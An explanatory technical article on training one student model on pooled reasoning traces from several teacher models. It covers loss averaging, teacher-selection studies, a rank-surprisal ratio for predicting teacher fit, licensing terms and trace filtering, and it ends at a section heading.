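# Training one model on reasoning traces from several different models

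## What it means to pool reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers often train one model, the student, on traces written by another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and the student is usually the smaller or newer model. A pool is a training set that contains traces from two or more teachers. The teachers may come from one model family or from several. Models in a family, such as Alibaba's Qwen models or OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, share an architecture and a training lineage.

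Pooling traces can help because different models solve problems differently, which exposes the student model to more ways of reaching an answer. The drawbacks are that the student also trains on several sets of mistakes and mannerisms, and that some of the traces usually come from a weaker teacher than the best one available.

Traces can differ widely even on a small problem, such as finding the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99. Here are three invented traces, starting with a terse one from Teacher A.

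> There are 50 odd numbers from 1 to 99. The first n odd numbers sum to n². 50² = 2500.

Teacher B thinks aloud, slips, and recovers.

> Okay, let me pair them up. 1 + 99 = 100, 3 + 97 = 100, and so on. How many numbers are there, 49? Wait, (99 − 1)/2 + 1 = 50, so 25 pairs. 25 × 100 = 2500. Let me check a small case: 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and two pairs of 8 also make 16. Good.

Teacher C takes a longer way round and lays it out in steps.

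> Step 1: The whole numbers from 1 to 99 sum to 99 × 100 / 2 = 4950.
> Step 2: The even ones sum to 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2 × 1225 = 2450.
> Step 3: 4950 − 2450 = 2500.

All three traces end at 2500, so an answer filter, which keeps only traces whose final answer matches the known correct one, would keep them all. But their methods differ. One uses a remembered identity, another uses pairing, and the third uses subtraction. The traces also differ in style, which here means everything about the form of a trace apart from its correctness, such as its length, backtracking, layout and stock phrases.

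### The fine-tuning loss

Students learn from traces by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each example contains a problem, the teacher's trace enclosed between two markers, and the final answer. *Compress-Distill* (2026), a study of shortened traces, uses this format and computes the loss only on the teacher's text, not the problem. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues do the same in *Learning to Reason* (2025) and call it the community standard.

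For a problem *x* and a trace *y* of |*y*| tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with its current weights θ, gives to the teacher's next token after reading the problem and the trace so far. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, one at 0.5 costs 0.7, and one at 0.01 costs 4.6. The loss is the average surprisal of the trace, and training adjusts the weights to bring it down.

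The formula doesn't account for whether a step is true or useful, so Teacher B's "49?" counts as much as the correction after it. *VCORE* (2025) criticizes the standard loss for treating every token as equally informative and reliable, and proposes a different weighting. The formula also doesn't record which teacher wrote each trace. In plain mixing, developers shuffle all the traces together without marking the teachers, so the student is trained on several incompatible continuations of the same problem and can use only the preceding text to infer which teacher it should be predicting.

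### Why long-winded teachers count for more

The formula above covers one trace. To train on many, developers have to average again, and there are two common ways to do it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's account of how it built a model of that name, writes out both. With $\ell_{i,t}$ for the surprisal of token *t* in trace *i*, and *N* traces in all, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i |y_i|} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

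The training loss can weight every token equally or every trace equally. The choice makes little difference for a single teacher whose traces are similar in length. In a pool where the teachers' traces differ in length, it can determine which teacher influences the student most.

Suppose two teachers contribute 1,000 traces each, one averaging 12,000 tokens per trace and the other 4,000. The first supplies 12 million of the pool's 16 million tokens. When the loss is averaged over tokens, it provides three quarters of the training signal, although it wrote half of the traces. In general, a teacher with $n_k$ traces of mean length $L_k$ provides a share $n_k L_k / \sum_j n_j L_j$ of that signal.

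Real gaps in trace length can be wider than that. Shmidman and colleagues collected correct solutions to the same 242,000 mathematics problems from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. They trained separate students on the two sets, but if they had pooled the sets, R1 would have supplied about 82% of the tokens. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to score reasoning, lists mean trace lengths for seven models in one experiment, from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 2,773 for DeepSeek-R1. In a pool with equal numbers of traces from all seven, R1 would supply a quarter of the tokens and gpt-oss-120b less than a twentieth.

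NVIDIA ran into this problem when fine-tuning in a single stage made Nemotron 3 Super markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. It restored the lost ability by training in two stages, first with the token average to instil strong reasoning, then with the per-trace average to stop long outputs from dominating. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) gives the reasoning and the final answer equal weight within each example, then averages equally over examples.

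As a side effect, averaging over traces gives each token of a 4,000-token trace three times the weight of a token in a 12,000-token one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, works through the same trade-off for reinforcement learning, with per-token gradients of 0.25 in a short sequence and 0.14 in a longer one. The extra weight also falls on the opening tokens, which strongly influence which teacher's style the student follows for the rest of its answer. If the two teachers always open differently, a student that fitted the token average perfectly would start like each of them half the time, while one that fitted the per-trace average perfectly would start like the terse teacher three times in four.

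A teacher's share of the tokens is also only a rough guide to its influence, because tokens that the student already predicts well barely change its weights. Shmidman and colleagues trained two students, one of which, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, had already been trained on R1 traces. Its loss on R1's traces started low and stayed there, while its loss on gpt-oss's traces started much higher and fell gradually. If R1 had supplied 82% of the tokens in a pool, it would probably have accounted for less than 82% of the change in that student's weights.

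### The DeepSeek-R1 precedent

Distillation is older than reasoning models, but its present form dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek built R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the successful ones. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1's precursor learned to check and revise its own work through this kind of training, and that its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

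DeepSeek's original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company trained a set of smaller students without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems. It sampled several responses to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on these examples. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, and it solved 47.0%.

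*Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with visible traces, including R1, made it possible to train small models on those traces, and that many open projects then tried to replicate DeepSeek's student models. By July 2026, *The Trace Is the Teacher* (Rodriguez, 2026) described reasoning distillation as one of the most common techniques in frontier AI.

Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that reasoning traces now mainly give a model its initial reasoning behaviour, during fine-tuning or the stage just before it, and that long rounds of filtering and reinforcement learning follow. On this account, distillation contributes a shrinking share of the finished model's performance. Traces can also be used at the end of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The flagship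 had a final round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, to fill gaps such as unfamiliar tool formats. The smallest model skipped that round in favour of multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the teachers correct the student's own attempts.

The choice of teachers depends partly on which developers let others see their models' traces. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described the company's defences against outsiders trying to extract its models' exact reasoning. The same week, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, which found that Chinese developers were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train on American models' output. Open models have no such defences, and most teachers in published pools are open models.

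### How a pool comes about

Some developers pool traces on purpose. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA assigned teachers largely by subject. It refreshed its competition mathematics, programming and science data with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It took software engineering examples from Qwen3-Coder-480B, recorded that model and MiniMax M2.5 at work in command-line tools, and used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B for code that runs on graphics chips. A student trained this way may rarely see two teachers answer the same problem, unlike a student trained on a pool where every teacher answers every question.

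Other pools come from joining public datasets. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, as teachers behind open training sets. The OpenThoughts project of Guha and colleagues used R1 for its first large release, of 114,000 examples, and QwQ-32B for its third, of 1.2 million. Combining the two would create a pool with more than ten times as many examples from QwQ-32B as from R1. Developers routinely reuse data this way. The second OpenThoughts release included 600,000 examples from another project, OpenR1-Math, and Lambert notes that *Olmo 3* (2025), the recipe for a fully open reasoning model, uses OpenThoughts data. Joining datasets doesn't always add a teacher, because many open sets rely on R1 alone, so a developer has to check the origin of each part.

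A pool can also arise without anyone noticing, when the teacher itself learned from other models' output. A developer who used Nemotron 3 Super as the only teacher would be training on the output of a model that had learned from DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, MiniMax and GPT-OSS. DeepSeek reports that the web pages in the training data for R1's base model included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. It says it did not include such text deliberately, which is consistent with its statement, in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that R1's success did not hinge on training on its rivals' output. Still, such indirect learning means that "one teacher" is seldom a fully accurate description. The 800,000 examples did not come purely from R1 either, because DeepSeek had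 an older model, DeepSeek-V3, write the working for some of the tasks outside reasoning.

Hidden ancestry matters more because students may pick up lasting tendencies from their teachers as well as methods, even when the training text contains no mention of them. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments on pools measure the student with a few standard tests.

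- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard competition for secondary-school students with 30 problems a year, each with a number as its answer.
- MATH500 is a sample of 500 competition-style problems from a larger collection called MATH. Strong models are close to its ceiling: R1 scored 97.3% at its release.
- LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems sorted by date, so that testers can choose ones that appeared after a model's training data.

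The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

Scores are comparable only within one study. DeepSeek reports that its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scores 55.5% on AIME 2024, 92.8% on MATH500 and 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guha and colleagues report 51.3%, 88.0% and 33.2% for the same student. The gap of almost 16 points on GPQA Diamond is larger than the 12.4-point average lead that Guha and colleagues found for their own student over DeepSeek's. Scores also vary with the dates of the test problems. In Guha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's student scores 48.7% on LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to May 2024, but 34.5% on those from June 2024 to January 2025. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little unless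 the testers average over many attempts.

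## Choosing which models to learn from

In direct comparisons, the model that scores highest on a task is often not the best teacher, so a developer who chooses models for the pool by score alone may miss better ones.

### Eleven teachers and five students

In the widest comparison, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (January 2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues used 11 open reasoning models as teachers and had each solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times. They trained five student models on each teacher's traces separately, which gave 55 pairings with three runs each. They kept traces with wrong answers in the training data. Depending on the teacher, 78% to 86% of the checkable answers were correct.

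The table gives results for eight of the teachers and three of the students. Each score is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and AMC 2023 (an easier competition than AIME). DeepSeek-R1 is the updated version from May 2025.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B student | LLaMA-3.1-8B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
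| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 |

GPT-OSS-120B outscores both QwQ-32B and Qwen-3-8B, but the Qwen-2.5-7B student scored only 40.7 when trained on GPT-OSS-120B's traces, compared with 52.0 on traces from either of the other two. Even traces from Magistral-Small, the weakest of the 11 teachers on these tests, gave the student a score about 7 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B's did. With traces from the second-strongest teacher, Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, every student scored 5.6 to 8.5 points below its best result with any teacher. The strongest teacher, Qwen-3-30B-Thinking, was a safer choice. It was never the best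 teacher for any student, but its students scored at most 3.1 points below their best results.

Across all the pairings, a teacher's own score had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with its students' results (1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated). The teacher's number of parameters had almost no correlation with those results (0.01). The correlation with the teacher's score was strongest for the largest student (0.49) and disappeared for the smallest.

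The most useful row may be Qwen-3-4B-Thinking's, since it is the smallest teacher and presumably the cheapest to run. No student did more than 0.9 points better with any other teacher. In Yang and colleagues' own figures, it is just 0.6 points behind the best teacher for Qwen-3-14B, a gap that is probably noise, yet they mention it as a weak teacher that can fail a strong student.

Five of the 11 teachers and four of the five students are Qwen models, so belonging to the same model family may explain part of this, but not all of it. The Qwen students learned poorly from Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, and the LLaMA student did best with a Qwen teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found a similar reversal in pretraining, where a stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student, though that kind of distillation doesn't use reasoning traces.

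### The rank-surprisal ratio

Training a student on every candidate's traces is an expensive way to find the right one. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a number that would predict a teacher's fit, meaning how well its traces suit a particular student, before any training. They built it from two measurements of each token in a trace, both taken with the untrained student. One is surprisal, which is high when the student didn't expect the token. The other is rank, the token's place when the student's candidates for the next token stand in order of probability:

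$$\text{Rank}(y_t) = 1 + \#\{\,v : p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\}$$

Here *v* runs over the student's vocabulary, and the student's most probable token has rank 1. The two measurements don't always match. When the student's probability is spread over many continuations, a token with a probability of only 0.1 may still rank second.

The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace divides the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals, after cutting any rank above 100 down to 100:

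$$\text{RSR}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_t \min(\text{Rank}(y_t),\,100)}{\sum_t -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A lower ratio is better. A trace gets a low ratio when it contains many tokens that the student model gives a low probability but still ranks among its most likely candidates.

The next table shows how to calculate the ratio for three five-token fragments. The first uses values that Yang and colleagues measured on a GPT-OSS-20B trace with the Qwen-2.5-7B student. The other two are invented.

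| Fragment | Ranks after the cap | Surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check no extra trick:" | 100, 100, 18, 100, 13 | 7.28, 9.62, 4.91, 10.69, 4.50 | 331 / 37.00 = 8.9 |
| "So the answer is 50" | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.03 | 6 / 1.10 = 5.5 |
| "Maybe pair the outer terms" | 3, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 2.40, 1.60, 0.50, 1.30, 0.70 | 9 / 6.50 = 1.4 |

The GPT-OSS fragment is unlike what the student would write, since the student gave hundreds of other words a higher probability than "no" or "trick". The second fragment is so predictable that its total surprisal is very small. The third contains an idea that the student wouldn't usually have written but that is still plausible under its predictions, and it has by far the best ratio. Without the cap on ranks, "trick" alone would contribute 1,414 and the first fragment's ratio would be 57. The ratios of whole traces differ much less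 than those of these fragments. For the Qwen-2.5-7B student, the teachers' averages range from 2.78 (QwQ-32B) to 3.83 (GPT-OSS-20B).

A simpler approach is to choose the traces with the lowest surprisal. GRAPE, an earlier method that *LARK* (2026) describes, does this by scoring each trace on the average log-probability that the student gives its tokens. But training on predictable tokens barely changes the student. At each token, the loss raises the student's internal score for the teacher's choice in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student already gives it. That factor is 0.05 when *p* is 0.95, and 0.8 when *p* is 0.2.

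The measurements for Qwen-2.5-7B fit this account. Magistral-Small's traces had the lowest average surprisal, 0.55, and produced a middling student. GPT-OSS-20B's had the highest, 1.36, and produced a poor one (42.7). QwQ-32B's averaged 0.82 and produced a student that tied for the best. DeepSeek-R1's had almost the same average, 0.83, but produced a student almost 5 points weaker than QwQ's. The two teachers differed more in average token rank, which with the cap was 2.48 for R1 and 2.28 for QwQ, so their ratios were 3.00 and 2.78.

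Dividing one sum by the other also avoids a numerical trap. If one worked out rank over surprisal for each token and averaged the results, tokens with almost no surprisal would swamp everything else, and the averages do in fact run into the tens of millions. Weighting each token's ratio by its surprisal removes the problem, because the surprisals cancel:

$$\frac{\sum_t s_t \,(r_t/s_t)}{\sum_t s_t} = \frac{\sum_t r_t}{\sum_t s_t}$$

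where $r_t$ is the rank and $s_t$ the surprisal of token *t*.

### How far to trust the ratio

Across the five students, the rank correlation between the ratio and training results averaged 0.86 in absolute value and ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The correlation is negative because lower ratios go with higher scores. Average surprisal reached 0.49 and average rank 0.59. The best alternative, at 0.65, was a crude score that ignores the student and uses only a trace's length and its use of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

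The correlation will probably be somewhat lower on new models, because Yang and colleagues compared different caps on the same pairings that gave them the 0.86. It fell to 0.82 with a cap of 500, and to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. The ratio is also less specific to each student than "fit" suggests. When Yang and colleagues calculated it with Qwen-3-14B and used it to predict the results of all five students, the correlation was still 0.79. Much of what the ratio measures is apparently that some teachers write traces that suit most students.

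The ratio also fails to identify Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus as a bad teacher. For the Qwen-3-14B student, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus had a better ratio than either GPT-OSS model, but the student scored 54.1 after learning from it, more than 12 points lower than after learning from either GPT-OSS model. The ratio misorders these teachers for the LLaMA, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3-4B students too. Guha and colleagues had already found that students that learned from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's programming traces scored 0.5% on programming tests, compared with 27.2% for those that learned from R1.

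Yang and colleagues also tested the ratio as a practical tool. For each student, they measured only 200 traces from each of six candidate teachers and trained on the teacher with the lowest ratio. That teacher was the best of the six for three students, and the other two scored less than 2 points below what they reached with their best teacher. This is weaker support than it seems, because Qwen-3-30B-Thinking had the lowest ratio every time and also the highest score of its own among the six, so choosing the top scorer would have led to the same five choices. The full set of 11 teachers is a harder test. In that set, QwQ-32B had the lowest ratio for the four larger students, and they did between 0.2 and 2.4 points better with it than with the top scorer.

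Yang and colleagues trained only on mathematics, although they also tested some student models on science questions. In the same study, they used the ratio to pick a trace for each problem separately.

### Two studies that disagree about QwQ-32B

Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 beat it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from each teacher. When trained on mathematics traces, QwQ's student averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, and R1's student averaged 64.8%. When trained on programming traces, QwQ's student averaged 29.5% on programming tests, and R1's student averaged 27.2%.

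Two months later, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, collected new answers from three teachers to problems from Guha and colleagues' dataset and drew the opposite conclusion. They wrote that QwQ-32B gave the weakest results and that teacher quality is a bottleneck in distillation.

| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 73.5 | 64.6 | 53.1 |
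| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 version | 67.7 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 62.7 | 53.1 | 44.4 |

Part of the conflict comes from treating the two versions of R1 as one. Guha and colleagues tested only the January version, so the May version's clear win doesn't contradict their result. In Su and colleagues' test, QwQ-32B led the January version by 3 points on AIME 2025 but trailed it by 5 points on AIME 2024 and by more than 6 on LiveCodeBench. Those two deficits still need an explanation, as does Yang and colleagues' finding that the May version was level with QwQ-32B or behind it for four of their five students.

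Differences between the students don't seem to be enough to explain the conflicting results. Su and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base, while Yang and colleagues used 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter students from the same generation. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 5.4 points higher with QwQ-32B than with the May R1, and the 14-billion-parameter student scored 0.3 points higher. An 8-billion-parameter student ought to fall somewhere between, but Su and colleagues' student scored about 11 points lower with QwQ-32B on both AIME tests.

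The amount of data is a more promising explanation. Su and colleagues don't state how many examples each teacher supplied, but it must have been a lot, because students trained on 31,600 examples elsewhere in their paper reached at most 41% on AIME 2024, while even the QwQ student in the teacher comparison reached 63%. Yang and colleagues used 5,000 problems. Perhaps traces that suit the student work better when there are few of them, and a stronger teacher's traces catch up once the student has seen enough to get used to their style. None of these studies tested that directly by training one student on increasing amounts of data from each teacher. Su and colleagues also note that their figures for the May R1 come from an early version of their main model, so that student's training may have differed from that of the other two.

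### More data, and stronger teachers

Even with a very large dataset, the choice of teacher can matter a lot. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave the same 1.89 million queries to three teachers (AM-Thinking-v1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1). They repeated each query until the teacher's response passed an automatic check, so every query had an accepted response from all three. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each teacher's responses.

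The student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's traces scored 72.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 62.2% for Qwen3-235B-A22B's student and 52.8% for R1's. It also led on AIME 2024, MATH500 and LiveCodeBench. But Qwen3-235B-A22B was the strongest teacher on AIME 2025. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) reports a score of 81.5% for it, 74.4% for AM-Thinking-v1 and 70.0% for R1. AM-Thinking-v1's student therefore came within about 2 points of its teacher, while Qwen3-235B-A22B's student was about 19 points behind and R1's about 17.

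Tian and colleagues attribute the better results from AM-Thinking-v1's traces to their quality, citing their low perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model assigns the text higher probability. Measured with a 32-billion-parameter model, mean perplexity was 2.5 for AM-Thinking-v1's traces, 2.9 for R1's and 3.0 for Qwen3's. But perplexity doesn't explain the difference between the other two teachers, since R1's student did worse than Qwen3's on three of the four tests. Length doesn't explain the result either. AM-Thinking-v1's responses averaged 3,757 tokens and R1's 3,785, although AM-Thinking-v1 wrote more very short and very long ones. A more likely reason is that AM-Thinking-v1 and the student share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers were also testing their own team's model, which is a reason to want the result replicated.

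*Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026) studies much newer models on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model must work from a long document supplied with the question. The student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 13.7% before training. The researchers trained it on the same questions with answers from three teachers. Trace lengths in the table are medians, in tokens.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's trace length | Student's trace length |
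|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |

Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, but its student was the weakest. That student trailed GLM-5.2's by about two tasks, so it is fairer to call the two students equal. Even so, Kimi-K3's 6-point lead over GLM-5.2 did not appear in their students' results.

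Trace length may be the reason. Each student wrote traces about as long as its teacher's, but Kimi-K3's student couldn't solve hard tasks in a short trace as Kimi-K3 could. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who brushes off personal questions. Both teachers, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, passed. Kimi-K3's student wrote a 155-token trace and missed the rule about personal questions, while Qwen3.8-2.4T's student used 408 tokens to go through the rules one at a time and followed it.

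*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) isolates the effect of brevity better by comparing two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers, one of which had extra training to keep its reasoning short. The teachers were almost equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but the student of the terse teacher reached 56.88%, while the student of the other reached 58.96%. The students were trained with a form of reinforcement learning that also copies the teacher's token preferences, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary fine-tuning. Longer traces are not always better, however. In Yang and colleagues' study, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than Qwen-3-235B-Thinking for every student, although its traces averaged 9,070 tokens and Qwen-3-235B-Thinking's averaged 12,571.

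The choice of teacher can matter less after reinforcement learning. In the CL-bench study, the students of Qwen3.8-2.4T and GLM-5.2 were 3 points apart after fine-tuning and 0.1 apart after reinforcement learning on the same questions. But on CL-bench Life, a related benchmark about everyday situations, the gap widened from 2.2 points to 4.7.

### When the stronger teacher is the right choice

A teacher's ability still matters. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) looks at tasks that a small student can't handle on its own, such as work with a company's private data. In its experiments with Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, the advantages of a stronger teacher could outweigh any mismatch with the student, largely because more training data became available. The paper recommends first checking that distillation improves on the untrained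 student, which earlier studies often didn't do, and then preferring the better-performing teacher when candidates differ substantially.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on the output of two 8-billion-parameter teachers, one a reasoning model and the other not. On summaries, the reasoning model's student scored 75.1. The other student scored 56.9, which was statistically indistinguishable from the untrained model's score.

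The same study had a third teacher, a larger commercial system. Its student came second on summaries, with 71.0, but first on classification, with 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two. That student's training set included extra synthetic data, so the teacher may not be the only reason for its scores. Guha and colleagues saw a similar split in a cleaner comparison. A student trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics traces did better in mathematics and science than one trained on R1's, but worse in programming, at 10.9% against 14.9%. It is reasonable to use each teacher for the subject it teaches best, as NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Super does, provided the teachers have been tested by subject.

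### Hidden traces and terms of use

Some of the strongest models aren't available as teachers because their providers don't show the full traces. Guha and colleagues list Gemini among the models with visible traces, but by mid-2025 Google had replaced its raw traces with summaries. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were also returning summaries from their newest reasoning models.

A summary is a poor substitute for a full reasoning trace because it reports the model's conclusions and leaves out most of the false starts and checks. A student trained on summaries therefore learns little about how to work a problem out. The results for terse teachers suggest that this would hurt the student's performance, although those teachers' traces did include all the reasoning they used. A closed model can still help in other ways. For example, Guha and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty of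 programming questions and used open models to generate the traces.

Contracts also limit which models a developer can learn from. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had terms that barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. A developer would need to ask a lawyer whether a narrow in-house model "competes" with a general assistant. Providers revise these terms, so a developer should read the version in force when it collects the traces and keep a copy.

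Licensing is usually simpler for open models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allows distillation. The Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which puts no special limits on their output. Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and later versions allow training on the output, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. That condition can also apply when a pool includes traces from a model built on Llama, such as Nemotron-Super, one of the 11 teachers above.

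### A cheap way to rank the candidates

These results suggest a pilot in which cheap measurements remove most of the candidates and short training runs decide between the rest.

1. List the models whose full traces are available and whose terms allow the intended use. Include a small reasoning model from the student's own family as well as the top scorers.
2. Draw about 200 problems from the target task and collect one trace per problem from each candidate. Record the share of correct answers and the average length.
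3. Calculate each candidate's rank-surprisal ratio with the actual student and a cap of 100. Yang and colleagues scored 5,000 traces with a 7-billion-parameter student in under an hour on one H200 graphics processor, so 200 should take a few minutes. Treat small differences as ties. Their estimates from 200 traces differed from those for the full sets by up to about 0.07.
4. Keep the two or three candidates with the lowest ratios, and add the one with the highest score of its own if it isn't among them. The ratio may be wrong about it, and strong teachers may gain ground as the data grows.
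5. Train the student on 1,000 traces from each finalist and then on 5,000, using the same problems throughout. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, a run with 5,000 traces took about 7 hours on eight H200s.
6. Test every student, and the untrained model, on the target task with several attempts per problem. Add a few tests of other abilities. In the CL-bench study, GLM-5.2's student improved by 6 points on the target and lost 9 on AdvancedIF, a test of following instructions.

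If two finalist models switch ranks between the 1,000-trace and 5,000-trace runs, the larger run's ranking is more reliable. A third run with more data is worth doing before ordering a full dataset from either model.

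## Filtering the traces, and the errors that get through

After the teacher models solve the training problems, the developer usually discards the traces that look bad, mainly by checking whether the final answer is correct. This check misses traces that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, although errors in the training text harm student models less than one might expect.

### The usual steps

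Most developers sample several traces per problem from each teacher. With eight samples, a teacher that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of supplying at least one correct trace. Repeated sampling can also make up for having fewer problems. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students on correct traces for 500 problems, each sampled 128 times, and got almost the same results as with 16,000 problems sampled four times each.

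Next, an answer filter compares each trace's final answer with a key or, for code, runs tests. It can reject correct traces as well as wrong ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) examined six graduate-level science questions on which four models all gave the same answer, but that answer didn't match the key. In two cases the models were right and the program had misread their answers, for example when they wrote "1, 2, and 4" and the key had "1, 2, 4". In a third, the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same energy per gram. An answer filter would have rejected all four models' traces on those questions.

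Developers also remove duplicates, so that one stock solution doesn't appear in the training set dozens of times. Matching text finds copies and near-copies but misses differently worded traces that use the same method. Simple rules catch broken traces, such as those that hit the length limit, repeat a phrase endlessly or never state an answer. They take little compute and need no answer key, but filtering traces by appearance can make the student worse. When Guha and colleagues followed DeepSeek in dropping traces with long paragraphs from a set of mathematics traces, the student's mathematics score barely changed, but its programming score fell to 5.7%, compared with 14.9% after random selection.

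The last step, which many developers skip, is to have another model judge the reasoning. It is the only one of these steps that can catch a bad argument for a right answer, but the results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of rewards for sound reasoning, includes a judge prompt that lists guessing, skipped steps, logical errors and arithmetic errors as flaws, and instructs the judge to fail a solution if any earlier step is invalid. A judge that applied this literally would reject Teacher B's trace from the odd-numbers example because of the "49?" that Teacher B then corrected. It might also reject Teacher A's trace for skipping steps. A strict judge can therefore filter out the self-correction that makes reasoning traces useful.

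A judge model can miss errors that it shares with the model it grades. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Adding a second judge may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models pick the better of two responses, and found that the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was only 0.07, so pairing them as judges gives more independent evidence, though not always a more accurate verdict. None of these filtering steps is designed to remove a teacher's hidden traits.

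### Right answers from wrong reasoning

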